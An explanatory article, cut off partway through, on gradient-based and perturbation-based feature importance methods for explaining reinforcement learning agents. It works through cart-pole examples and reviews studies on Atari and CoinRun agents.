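# Feature importance methods for reinforcement learning: gradient-based and perturbation-based attribution, and the access each needs

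## What does a feature importance score say about a reinforcement learning policy?

Feature importance methods for reinforcement learning aim to explain why a trained agent acts as it does by scoring each part of its input, such as a pixel in a game frame or a speed sensor reading. The score indicates how much that part mattered to an action or to an estimate of future reward. Many of the methods come from earlier work on classifiers, models that sort images or records into categories. The methods differ in how they compute the score and in how much access to the agent they need.

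### The agent loop

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. At each step, the agent receives an observation and takes an action. The environment then changes and returns a reward, and this repeats until the episode ends.

The cart and pole is a standard small test case. Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, the documentation page for a widely used version, describes a pole standing upright on a cart that runs along a frictionless track. The agent observes four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. It has two actions, pushing the cart left or right with a fixed force, and earns a reward of 1 for every step. The episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed.

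The policy is the rule, learned or written, by which the agent turns an observation into an action or into probabilities over actions. It can be a few lines of code or a large neural network. The return is the sum of the rewards from some step onwards, which in this task is simply the number of steps the pole stays up. Many algorithms shrink later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that the return from step $t$ becomes $G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$

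OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening page of an introductory course on reinforcement learning, distinguishes observations from states. A state is a complete description of the world at one moment, while an observation may omit some of it. Research papers often use "state" for both.

### The outputs behind one push

A neural network policy does not usually output the word "right". It outputs action scores, and a final step turns these into a choice. Some policies produce logits, one unbounded number per action, which a function called softmax converts into probabilities:

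$$p(\text{right}) = \frac{e^{z_R}}{e^{z_R} + e^{z_L}}$$

Here $z_R$ and $z_L$ are the logits for right and left. Other agents estimate a Q-value for each action, which is the expected return from taking that action and then following the policy. These agents normally take the action with the highest Q-value. Many agents also estimate a state value, which is the expected return from the current state. The true state value is the average of the Q-values, weighted by the probability of each action.

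A feature is one part of the observation that receives a score, such as a pixel, a patch of an image, an object or a named variable like the pole's angle. An importance score, or attribution, is the number a method assigns to a feature for one output of the policy. The choice of output matters because it changes the meaning of a question like "why did it push right?"

An invented example makes this concrete. Suppose that a cart-pole policy has the logits

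$$z_R = 0.5x + 10\theta + 2\omega, \qquad z_L = 0.5x - 10\theta - 2\omega$$

where $x$ is the cart's position, $\theta$ the pole's angle in radians and $\omega$ its angular velocity, all positive to the right. The cart stands at $x = 2$, close to the end of the track. The pole leans about three degrees to the right ($\theta = 0.05$) and is still falling that way ($\omega = 0.25$). One simple way of scoring a feature is to replace it with zero and see what changes. The logits and probabilities below follow from the formulas. The Q-values are made up to fit the situation, in steps of survival.

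| Output | Observation unchanged | Cart position set to 0 | Pole angle set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit for right | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Probability of right | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Q-value of right | 300 | 450 | 310 |
| Q-value of right minus Q-value of left | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| State value | 298 | 448 | 307 |

The cart's position is the more important feature for the logit but has no importance for the probability, because it adds the same amount to both logits and softmax depends only on the difference between them. The Q-value of pushing right depends heavily on position, because a cart near the end of the track has little room to recover. But position lowers the Q-value of pushing left just as much, so it doesn't explain why the agent preferred right. The state value is about how long the pole will stay up, not about the push. The policy favours right in all three columns, so a score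 that registered only a change of preferred action would be zero for both features.

Published methods differ in which output they explain. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists four methods that alter the input image and measure the effect on both the policy and the state value, four that measure the effect on Q-values, and one that measures the effect on the advantage, which is the Q-value minus the state value. Two importance maps of the same game frame can therefore differ without either being wrong.

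A policy with several continuous actions also requires choosing which output or combination of outputs to explain. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) explains a controller for industrial air compressors by attributing the sum of all its action outputs. If a sensor reading raises the setting of one compressor and lowers that of another by the same amount, the two effects cancel in the sum.

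*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) sorts the possible targets into behaviour, outcomes and predictions. In the cart-pole task, behaviour is the probability of pushing right, the outcome is how long the pole stays up, and a prediction is the agent's own estimate of that time. Beechey et al. argue that earlier work using Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing credit, often failed to distinguish the three and did not explain outcomes. The distinction matters because an agent's value estimate can react strongly to a feature that has little effect on the real return, and a score for the estimate would not reveal the error.

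### One decision or many

A feature importance score can describe a single decision or a whole policy. A local score applies to one observation, such as the moment when the pole leans three degrees to the right. A global score summarises many observations, usually by averaging. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) places feature importance among explanations of single actions, where it supplies the "immediate context" of a choice. The survey separates it from explanations of the training process and of long-term behaviour. Its feature importance category includes decision-tree policies and explanations in words as well as scores.

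When the observation is an image, local scores are usually shown as a saliency map, a heat map laid over the frame. A bar chart serves the same purpose for an observation with four named variables.

Averaging signed scores can hide a feature's influence. For a task with two actions, *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) codes the actions as −1 and 1, so a positive score favours the second action and a negative score the first. The pole's angle would score positive when the pole leans right and negative when it leans left. Over a long episode these scores would average out near zero, although the angle decides almost every push. *ReShap* therefore averages the absolute values for its overall charts, which keeps the size of the influence but discards its direction.

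The same charts illustrate a second difficulty. Qian and colleagues scored three agents trained by different algorithms on the video game Ms. Pac-Man. One agent took the same action throughout the recorded play, and its scores were negligible for every feature. Those scores accurately describe that agent in those games, but they don't show which features matter for playing well.

A global average can also hide a feature that matters for only one action. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) reports that, in a simulated warehouse, a feature marking a good shelf was critical to the "load" action but had much lower average importance over the entire policy. One remedy would be to compute a separate average for each action.

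Global scores can also measure different things. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) applies two global methods to a medical policy. One cuts a feature's connections into the network and measures the effect on the policy's results, for example a fall in the probability of survival. The other permutes the feature's values and measures how much the choice of treatment changes. A feature could rank high on the second measure and low on the first if changing it switches the policy between treatments that work about equally well.

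### Two ways to compute a score

The two main families of methods differ in whether they need the policy to be differentiable. A function is differentiable at a point if a tiny change in input produces a proportional change in output, and the derivative is the ratio of the output change to the input change. In the invented policy above, increasing the pole's angle by 0.001 radians raises the logit for right by 0.01, so the derivative is 10.

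Neural networks with standard layers behave this way almost everywhere, but a rule such as "push right if the angle is above zero" does not. The output jumps at zero, and at any other angle a tiny change has no effect, so the derivative there is zero and carries no information. Decision trees consist of such rules, and Milani and colleagues list the lack of differentiability among the drawbacks of trees. Picking the action with the highest score also produces jumps, so even for a neural network the derivative has to be taken from the action scores rather than the chosen action.

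A gradient-based method computes the derivative of a chosen output with respect to each feature, or passes a similar signal backwards through the network. A feature scores high if changing it slightly would change the output a lot.

A perturbation-based method alters a feature, runs the policy on the altered observation, and compares the new output with the old one. A larger difference gives the feature a higher score.

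The derivative and the replacement test can rank the same features in opposite orders. In the example, the derivative of the logit for right is 0.5 for the cart's position and 10 for the pole's angle, so the angle appears far more important. But setting each feature to zero changes the logit by 1.0 for position and 0.5 for the angle, so position ranks first. The derivative measures the rate of change at one point, while the replacement test measures the effect of a particular change, here two units of position or three degrees of angle.

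Gradient scores also depend on the units of each feature. Measuring the angle in degrees instead of radians reduces its derivative from 10 to about 0.17, below that of position. The compressor study recommends gradient scores for ranking features by influence and cautions against reading them in physical units. The example suggests that ranking also requires the features to share a common scale, as pixels do.

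### The size of the literature

Saulières counts 54 works on feature importance for reinforcement learning. Of these, 32 produce saliency maps: 15 use attention mechanisms, 10 use perturbation and 7 use gradients. Another 13 use SHAP, a set of tools for approximating Shapley values. SHAP includes both perturbation-based and gradient-based methods, because one common version alters the input and another passes signals backwards through the network. Saulières selected papers only up to 2024, so the counts leave out the most recent work.

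Attention maps, the largest group, show the weights that a policy computes while choosing an action to control how much each region of the image contributes. They require an architecture built for the purpose, so they cannot explain a finished policy that has no attention module. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes one such architecture, an agent with built-in attention by Mott and colleagues.

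### What differs from image classification

Milani and colleagues note that many of these methods can be adapted from classification by treating the state as the input and the action as the label. This analogy is useful for computing scores, but it leaves out several things. Most basically, as *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) points out, explanation research has mostly dealt with prediction from data, while a reinforcement learning agent interacts with an environment to maximise reward.

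A push to the right changes all later observations of the cart and pole, whereas a classifier's answer to one image has no effect on the next. The cart's position may contribute nothing to the current choice and still determine whether the episode ends ten steps later, and a score for the current choice will not reflect this. The policy also affects which observations the agent receives, so a global average of the scores describes feature importance only in the situations that agent encounters. A better or worse agent might encounter other situations and produce different averages.

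Actions in reinforcement learning often have no correct label either. Nothing in the cart-pole task marks "right" as the correct push at a given step. Either push earns a reward of 1, and either may be harmless when the pole is nearly upright. A person judging whether a policy's saliency map looks sensible therefore has less to check it against than someone checking an image classifier, who can see whether the highlighted pixels in a photograph of a dog fall on the dog. Whether saliency maps reflect what the policy uses is disputed.

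Finally, the policy may have memory. If the cart-pole observation left out both velocities, a single reading could not show whether the pole was falling or recovering, so the agent would have to compare successive readings. Some agents take several recent frames as one input, as those of Qian and colleagues do with four frames from Atari games. A method can then score the older frames along with the newest. Other agents use a recurrent network, which carries an internal summary from one step to the next. An action then depends partly on earlier observations, and a method that scores only the current one will miss their influence.

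## How do gradient-based methods score features?

A gradient-based method starts from one observation and one output of the policy, such as the logit for pushing the cart right. The network computes that output from the observation. The method then works backwards through the layers, multiplying their derivatives until it reaches the features. This is backpropagation, which is also used to train neural networks, but here it computes derivatives with respect to the observation instead of the network's weights.

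The simplest score is the derivative itself:

$$S_i = \frac{\partial f(o)}{\partial o_i}$$

Here $f$ is the chosen output, $o$ is the observation and $o_i$ is one feature. A single backward pass gives the derivative for every feature. For an Atari agent that receives four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, that means 28,224 scores.

### Which output to differentiate

Gradient-based methods differentiate the logits, the scores used to choose an action, because the chosen action itself changes only in jumps. The logits change smoothly with the observation and retain information that is lost once an action is chosen.

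Probabilities also change smoothly, but they flatten out when the policy is confident. With two actions, the derivative of the probability $p$ of pushing right is

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial o_i} = p(1-p)\left(\frac{\partial z_R}{\partial o_i} - \frac{\partial z_L}{\partial o_i}\right)$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is about 0.1 when $p$ is 0.88 and about 0.001 when $p$ is 0.999. For the same logit derivatives, every score is about a hundred times smaller in the second case. This doesn't change how features rank within one observation, but it makes scores from different observations hard to compare. Differentiating the gap between the two logits avoids the problem. It also gives a score of zero to a feature that raises both logits equally, as the cart's position did in the invented policy of the previous section.

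Continuous actions are simpler in one respect, because the policy's output is already a number, such as a joint's speed, that one can differentiate directly. Each action output has its own gradient. For simulated robot arms, *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) presents separate maps for movement up and down, left and right, and forward and backward.

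Some methods explain the size of an output rather than its derivative, and these need a reference point. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) studies a simulated arm in which each output changes one muscle's activation, on a scale from −1 to 1. It uses 0, which leaves the activation unchanged, as the reference. A score then describes a feature's share in the decision to tense or relax the muscle.

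### Jacobian saliency

Maps of the plain derivative are usually called Jacobian saliency maps, after the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of several outputs with respect to all inputs. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) applied the method, which came from earlier work on image classifiers, to game-playing agents. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) also cites an early use in *Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Ben-Zrihem and Mannor, 2016), and describes these maps as the main visualisation tool for deep reinforcement learning agents up to that time.

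The network of Wang and colleagues splits into two branches. One estimates the state value $V$ and the other estimates the advantage $A$ of each action, and a final layer combines them into Q-values. Their two maps show

$$\left|\nabla_o V(o)\right| \quad \text{and} \quad \left|\nabla_o A(o, a^*)\right|, \qquad a^* = \arg\max_a A(o, a)$$

The symbol $\nabla_o$ stands for the derivatives with respect to every pixel. The best action $a^*$ only determines which output to differentiate. The absolute value keeps the size of each derivative and drops its sign. The method requires no changes to the network, and the backward pass runs through every layer between the output and the frame.

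In the racing game Enduro, the value map highlighted the score display and the road, especially the horizon where new cars appear. The advantage map was nearly empty on an open road but showed strong highlights when a car was directly ahead. This fits the game because steering hardly matters until a collision is close. The published illustration covers only two moments, and Wang and colleagues used it to explain their network rather than to test the maps.

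They also report that in the game Seaquest, the Q-values of the best and second-best actions differed by about 0.04 on average, while the average state value was about 15. This difference in scale supports separating value from advantage. A map of one Q-value may therefore mostly show what makes the situation good or bad, and little about the choice of action.

A map made by differentiating the advantage branch's raw output includes any effect that raises every advantage equally. Such an effect doesn't change the Q-values, because the final layer subtracts the average advantage over all actions. Subtracting that average before differentiating removes this shared effect from the map.

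Later work uses the term "Jacobian saliency" loosely. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) defines it as the derivatives of the output logits with respect to a stack of frames, although Wang and colleagues' network outputs Q-values. *Robust Dual View Deep Agent* (2018) differentiates both the policy and the value for agents in a first-person game. Its saliency maps were brightest around the monster in a shooting task and around medical kits in a gathering task, which the paper takes as a sign of reasonable learning.

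### A saturated policy

The plain derivative can miss a feature that has already done its work. Suppose a pole-balancing task allows larger tilts than the standard one, and a policy's preference for pushing right is

$$f(\theta, x) = \tanh(10\theta) + 0.1x$$

where $\theta$ is the pole's angle in radians and $x$ the cart's position. The function tanh is S-shaped. It rises steeply around zero and flattens out near −1 and 1. At $\theta = 0.3$ and $x = 1$ the preference is 1.095, and 0.995 of this comes from the angle. Yet the derivative is 0.099 for the angle and 0.100 for the position, so the two features look equally important.

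This is saturation. The angle has pushed the preference almost as high as it can, so a slightly different angle would barely change it. The derivative is correct about small changes and says little about where the preference came from. Three refinements of the gradient give different scores here:

| Method | Pole angle | Cart position |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.099 | 0.100 |
| Gradient times input | 0.030 | 0.100 |
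| SmoothGrad, noise of 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| SmoothGrad, noise of 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.995 | 0.100 |

Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the feature's current value:

$$S_i = o_i \, \frac{\partial f(o)}{\partial o_i}$$

Multiplying the gradient by the feature's value removes the dependence on units, because switching from radians to degrees changes the derivative and the value by reciprocal factors. In the invented linear policy of the previous section, this method would give 1.0 for the cart's position and 0.5 for the pole's angle, which is exactly how much the logit changes when each is set to zero. The method does not fix saturation. In the table, the angle now scores less than a third as much as the position. The method also gives a score of zero to any feature whose value is zero, such as a black pixel or a perfectly upright pole,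 even if the policy reacts strongly to that feature.

SmoothGrad addresses noise. The derivatives of a deep network can vary sharply between almost identical images, which produces speckled maps. SmoothGrad makes $N$ copies of the observation, adds random noise $\varepsilon_n$ to each, and averages the gradients:

$$S_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\partial f(o + \varepsilon_n)}{\partial o_i}$$

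Beylier and colleagues used 20 copies and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, so each map took 20 backward passes through an unchanged network. In the saturated example, noise of that size sometimes moves the angle back to the steep part of the curve, and the average derivative rises to 0.49. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the average stays near 0.10, so the amount of noise determines which feature appears more important.

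### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients deal with saturation directly. The method picks a baseline observation $b$ that stands for the absence of the features, moves in a straight line from $b$ to the real observation, and averages the derivatives along the way:

$$S_i = (o_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(b + \alpha(o - b)\big)}{\partial o_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the line starts at an angle and position of zero. The derivative for the angle is 10 at the start and falls to 0.099 at the end. Averaging this derivative over the line and multiplying by 0.3 gives the angle a score of 0.995. The derivative for the position is the same everywhere on the line, and the position scores 0.1.

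The two scores add up to 1.095, which is exactly the difference between the output at the real observation and the output at the baseline. This property, called completeness, means that the scores divide the whole difference among the features.

Computers approximate the integral with a handful of points, which can break completeness. Ten evenly spaced points at $\alpha = 0.1, 0.2, \dots, 1$ give the angle a score of only 0.846, because they miss the steepest part near the start. Using the midpoints of the ten intervals gives 0.995. Comparing the sum of the scores with the actual change in output is a simple way to catch such errors.

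Completeness holds for any baseline, but the scores depend on the baseline chosen. With a baseline angle of 0.2 instead of 0, the policy is already saturated at the start of the line, and the angle scores 0.031. A black frame is a common baseline for images, but *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* reports better results for its robot arms with the average of the recorded images. A known weakness of a black baseline is that black objects score zero, because $o_i - b_i = 0$ for their pixels.

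### What integrated gradients found in a CoinRun agent

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes one of the most detailed applications of gradient-based attribution. The agent played CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels in which it must dodge enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin. The coin is the only reward, so the state value is in effect the estimated chance of completing the level, slightly discounted for time.

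They scored the activations of a hidden layer instead of pixels. If $A(o)$ stands for that layer's activations and $F$ for the rest of the network, then $V(o) = F(A(o))$, and the scores are

$$\left(\int_0^1 \nabla_a F\big(\alpha A(o)\big)\, d\alpha\right) \odot A(o)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The baseline is a layer with all activations at zero, and the scores sum to $V(o) - F(0)$. The backward pass touches only the layers above the chosen one, here the third of five convolutional layers. A further step grouped the layer's channels into a few types that responded to recognisable objects, such as coins or buzzsaws. A positive score meant that an object raised the estimated chance of success.

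The trained agent failed about one level in 200, and the scores helped trace some of these failures. In one case, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw, and the agent, which had no memory, drifted too far right in mid-air and hit the buzzsaw when it reappeared. The scores also helped find mistakes in the value estimate. The estimate once rose from 95% to 98% because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. Another time, it fell from 94% to 85% because the network mistook the crouching agent for a buzzsaw.

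Hilton and colleagues then tested their interpretation by editing the network. They changed the next layer's weights so that it ignored the activations they had identified with one kind of object, and ran each version on 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels failed, by cause.

| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
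| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Edited to ignore buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Edited to ignore left-moving enemies | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |

The edits mainly caused the expected failures, which is much stronger evidence than a plausible picture. Collisions with right-moving enemies may have risen because enemies can turn around. But when the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible in the game itself, the original network failed 32.20% of levels because of them. The network must have other ways to detect buzzsaws, which the scores had not identified.

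Some scores also had the wrong sign. One buzzsaw received positive and negative scores at neighbouring positions. The researchers' best guess is that correlated features make the division of credit between them arbitrary. For example, coins and long walls both appear at the end of a level. If reaching the end should raise the value by 2%, the network could learn +1% for each, or +3% for coins and −1% for walls, with much the same result. Both divisions add up to the same total, so completeness does not favour either one. Scores also behaved strangely in frames with extreme outputs, and the researchers had no good explanation.

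The method worked far less well on agents trained with less variety. Two researchers judged what percentage of the features picked out by the scores made sense. Their ratings ranged from about 4% to 53% for agents trained on 100 levels, and from 70% to 96% for agents trained on 100,000. The agents trained on 100 levels also completed fewer than two-thirds of unseen levels. The ratings were subjective and not fully blind. Hilton and colleagues suggest that varied training produces interpretable features, but they call this explanation highly unproven.

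### Guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM

Guided backpropagation tackles noisy maps by changing the backward pass itself. Many networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the signal at a unit whose input was negative. Guided backpropagation also blocks any signal that is itself negative. If $z$ is the unit's input and $g$ the signal arriving from above, the signal passed down is

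$$g' = \begin{cases} g & \text{if } z > 0 \text{ and } g > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The reasoning is that each unit detects an image feature, and a map should show what units detect rather than what they fail to detect. The rule affects only ReLU units.

Guided backpropagation discards negative signals at each ReLU, so its result is no longer a derivative of the policy. Suppose the pole's angle feeds two active ReLU units with a weight of 1 each. One raises the logit for right with a weight of 3, and the other lowers it with a weight of −2. The true derivative is 3 − 2 = 1, but guided backpropagation drops the −2 and returns 3. Final scores can still be negative, because the signal is multiplied by the first layer's weights, which can be negative, after it passes back through the last ReLU.

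Grad-CAM scores regions instead of single pixels. It extends an earlier technique, class activation mapping, which suited only certain network designs. It requires a convolutional layer, whose output is a set of small images called feature maps, each showing where one pattern occurs. Grad-CAM first gives each feature map $A^k$ a weight by averaging the derivatives of the chosen output $f$ over all $Z$ positions in the map:

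$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

It then adds up the weighted maps and keeps the positive part:

$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k w_k A^k\right)$$

The last step enlarges $L$ to the size of the frame. The backward pass stops at the chosen convolutional layer, so the method cannot explain a policy that takes four sensor values as input and has no convolutional layers. Averaging reduces noise, but it also gives a pattern the same weight wherever it occurs. This works better for detecting a dog anywhere in a photograph than for a game in which an enemy matters only when it is close.

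### How the maps compared on Atari agents

Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, compared six kinds of saliency map on agents playing Breakout and Seaquest. The agents included Q-value and actor-critic designs, with and without memory. The six maps came from the plain gradient, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM, the product of guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM, and two variants of their own that apply the guided rule within Grad-CAM. They judged the maps by eye and counted a highlight as stable if it appeared in most frames of a video.

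Plain gradients were so noisy that the researchers considered them poorly suited to debugging. Guided backpropagation gave the most stable maps and highlighted the most objects. Grad-CAM missed the oxygen bar and the collected divers in Seaquest, which both affect the score. It also often produced inverted maps that left the objects dark. Multiplying such a map by the guided backpropagation map erased the objects, so combining the two methods added nothing.

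The maps helped the team find programming errors. One agent seemed to be working well, scoring over 3,000 points in Seaquest, but the gradients in its value branch were strong and chaotic. The researchers traced this to a wrongly connected layer and a mistake in merging the two branches. In another map, fish at other depths than the agent's had weak gradients, which suggested that this high-scoring agent had learned to stay at one depth and shoot sideways.

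One of the new Grad-CAM variants highlighted objects after 325 episodes of training, when three-quarters of the agent's actions were still random. Learning was not visible in the rewards until about 1,500 episodes. The same variant produced no visible highlights for that agent once it was fully trained, so a blank map from this variant does not prove that an agent has learned nothing.

The most important negative result is that the researchers found no visible link between the Grad-CAM map and the action the agent took. They had expected the map to highlight the fish that the agent was chasing or avoiding, and they suspect that averaging over the feature maps blurs the differences between actions. On this evidence, the Grad-CAM maps were more useful for showing which objects a network had learned to detect than for explaining a particular action.

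Rosynski and colleagues also dispute a finding from image classification that guided backpropagation works like an edge detector and reveals little about what a network has learned. They base their argument on how the maps look, whereas the original finding came from tests with randomised weights.

In videos of gradient maps, scaling the colours separately for each frame makes the maps flash, because a weak gradient in one frame can look as bright as a strong gradient in the next. Rosynski and colleagues obtained smoother videos by scaling over the whole recording, which also made it easier to spot when the gradients were weak.

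### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts from the value of the output rather than its derivative. It treats that value as a quantity of relevance and distributes it backwards, so that each unit receives a share in proportion to its contribution:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{q_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} q_{i'j}} R_j$$

Here $R_j$ is the relevance of a unit in the upper layer, $R_i$ that of a unit in the layer below, and $q_{ij}$ the contribution of $i$ to $j$, for example its activation times the connecting weight. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. In the saturated example, LRP would divide 1.095 into 0.995 for the tanh term and 0.1 for the position. The angle is the only input to the tanh term, so it receives all 0.995. The calculation does not use the flat slope of tanh, so saturation does not distort the scores here.

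LRP also needs a rule for handling negative contributions. Suppose a unit with a relevance of 1 receives contributions of 3, 1 and −2. One common rule divides the relevance among the positive contributions only, which gives 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Another doubles the positive shares and offsets the excess by assigning negative relevance to the negative contribution, which gives 1.5, 0.5 and −1. Both sets of scores sum to 1. Beylier and colleagues used the positive-only rule for games and the other for muscle control, where inputs can be negative. In both cases, they used a separate rule for the first layer. LRP therefore needs each layer's weights and activations, and a suitable rule for each layer. DeepSHAP, a related backward method, aims to approximate Shapley values.

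Beylier and colleagues made the most extensive recent use of relevance scores on agents of this kind. They added up the relevance of the pixels in each object, such as the ball or the paddle, and tracked each object's share through training. They tested four learning algorithms, with ten agents each, on four Atari games. In Breakout, agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, which learn Q-values from stored experience, ended up with about 60% of the relevance on the bricks. Agents trained with A2C and PPO, which learn a policy from fresh experience, ended up with about 20% there.

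The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks. The scores of the DQN and QR-DQN agents collapsed, while those of the A2C and PPO agents barely changed. Changing the score display and the wall, which had little relevance, had no measurable effect on any of the agents. The maps had indicated a weakness that was not visible in the agents' scores in the normal game. Storing less past experience reduced the share of relevance on the bricks and made DQN agents more robust, although the effect was weaker for QR-DQN.

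A second experiment used the simulated arm, which had to press whichever of four buttons a coloured display indicated. When the buttons were fixed, the agents' sense of the arm's position received more relevance than their vision. When the buttons moved during training, the relevance of the buttons in the image rose significantly. Plain gradients also showed a rise, but the statistical test was inconclusive.

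In Breakout, other methods agreed with LRP on the overall pattern but differed on the amounts. SmoothGrad increased the importance of the bricks for A2C and PPO agents, possibly because noise spread from neighbouring objects. In a custom version of Pong, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and blurring each placed more than 60% of importance on the background, while LRP placed most of it on the objects. Beylier and colleagues cite LRP's sharper maps as a reason to prefer it, but this is a judgement about clarity, because nobody knows the correct share for the background. The three alternative methods calculated importance for the network's last hidden layer rather than for a particular action, so their agreement concerns which features affect the network, not why it chose one move.

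### The objection about unrealistic images

Greydanus and colleagues make a more basic objection to gradients. They argue that gradient maps are hard to interpret because following the gradient tends to lead away from realistic images. The gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the input increases the output fastest. For a game frame, that might mean brightening some scattered pixels and darkening others, which no state of the game would produce. The training frames also give the network little reason to respond sensibly to such changes.

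The derivatives are still correct for the frame in question. For a small change from $o$ to a realistic alternative $o'$, such as the same frame with a slightly blurred ball, they predict the effect on the output:

$$f(o') - f(o) \approx \sum_i \frac{\partial f(o)}{\partial o_i}\,(o'_i - o_i)$$

The gradient therefore contains the information about realistic changes, but a heat map shows each pixel's effect separately instead of adding the effects up. Greydanus and colleagues use the same relation to support their perturbation method, since blurring one region approximates the derivative in a single, visually meaningful direction. The approximation is less accurate when the blur is strong or the output is saturated.

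The later variants only partly address the objection. SmoothGrad averages away some of the scattered derivatives, but it runs the network on noisy frames that never appear in the game. Integrated gradients from a black baseline use dimmed frames, which are just as unrealistic. Hilton and colleagues scored features at a hidden layer, where a change means "less coin" rather than "a darker pixel", but a layer with all its activations scaled down may never occur in play either. LRP avoids altered inputs because it only redistributes what the network computed for the real frame. But its scores do not predict the effect of any particular change, which is why the test with recoloured bricks was needed.

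Rosynski and colleagues reply that the problem does not always arise, since guided backpropagation highlighted recognisable objects in Atari games. This reply is weak, because a rule that discards negative signals can make a map look cleaner without making it more accurate. In the robot-arm study, by contrast, researchers compared Grad-CAM and integrated gradients with occlusion, which covers part of the image and measures the effect, and judged the occlusion maps the easiest to interpret.

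The objection is weaker when the observation consists of a few named variables. For a cart-pole policy, for example, a slightly larger pole angle is an ordinary observation, so the derivative with respect to that angle describes a change that could really happen.

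## How do perturbation-based methods score features?

Perturbation-based methods share a basic recipe of four steps:

1. Choose a feature, such as a patch of the frame or the pole's angle.
2. Choose a baseline value to stand for its absence, such as black pixels or an angle of zero.
3. Submit the altered observation to the policy.
4. Compare the new output with the original one.

In symbols,

$$S_i = f(o) - f(o_{i \leftarrow b})$$

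where $f$ is the chosen output and $o_{i \leftarrow b}$ is the observation with feature $i$ replaced by the baseline value $b$. The recipe needs no derivatives, but every altered observation costs a query, meaning one more run of the policy.

Each step involves a choice. The feature may be a pixel, a patch or a whole object, and the comparison may cover one action or all of them. Beylier and colleagues compared hidden-layer activations instead of an output. Many of the methods below differ in only one or two of these choices, yet they can rank the same features in opposite orders.

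### Occlusion

Occlusion covers one square of the image at a time with a single colour, usually grey or black. Zeiler and Fergus introduced it for image classifiers in 2014. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, apply it to agents that estimate Q-values. They slide a square across the frame and give the pixels under it the score

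$$S = 1 - Q(o', a^*)$$

where $o'$ is the altered frame and $a^*$ is the action that the agent chose in the original frame. The constant 1 makes no difference once the scores are rescaled for display, so the pixels rank in the same order as they would by the fall in the Q-value, $Q(o, a^*) - Q(o', a^*)$. If covering the ball lowers the Q-value from 2.0 to 1.2, the ball's score is 0.8 on this second version. Covering a stretch of empty background might lower it by only 0.02.

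The size of the square affects the map. A large square covers several objects at once, so the map combines their effects, while a small one may leave enough of an object visible for the network to recognise it.

Greydanus and colleagues raise a more serious problem. A grey square removes information but also adds a new shape with its own colour and sharp edges. In their example, the square makes a classifier more confident that it is seeing an elephant. In a game such as Breakout, a network might respond to the square as if it were a brick. The output then changes because of what the square adds, but the method wrongly attributes the change to the pixels underneath.

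### Local blur

Greydanus and colleagues therefore blur a small region instead of covering it. If $I$ is the frame and $A(I)$ is a blurred copy of the whole frame, the altered frame is

$$I' = I \odot (1 - M) + A(I) \odot M$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The mask $M$ is a soft spot centred on the location being tested. At the centre the altered frame is mostly the blurred copy, and further out it fades back into the original. The mask is bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 5 pixels, so at 15 pixels from the centre its weight is about 1% of the peak. Because the edges are soft, no new outline appears. If the spot falls on the ball in Pong, the ball's pixels spread out and its exact position becomes less certain.

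The score for the policy is half the squared change in the logits, summed over all actions:

$$S_\pi = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \left(z_a(o) - z_a(o')\right)^2$$

Greydanus and colleagues used logits because these gave sharper maps than probabilities. Testing every fifth pixel in each direction of an 80 by 80 frame takes 256 blurred frames. The method then enlarges the coarse map to the size of the game screen.

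Their agents also estimate the state value, which gets a map of its own:

$$S_V = \frac{1}{2}\left(V(o) - V(o')\right)^2$$

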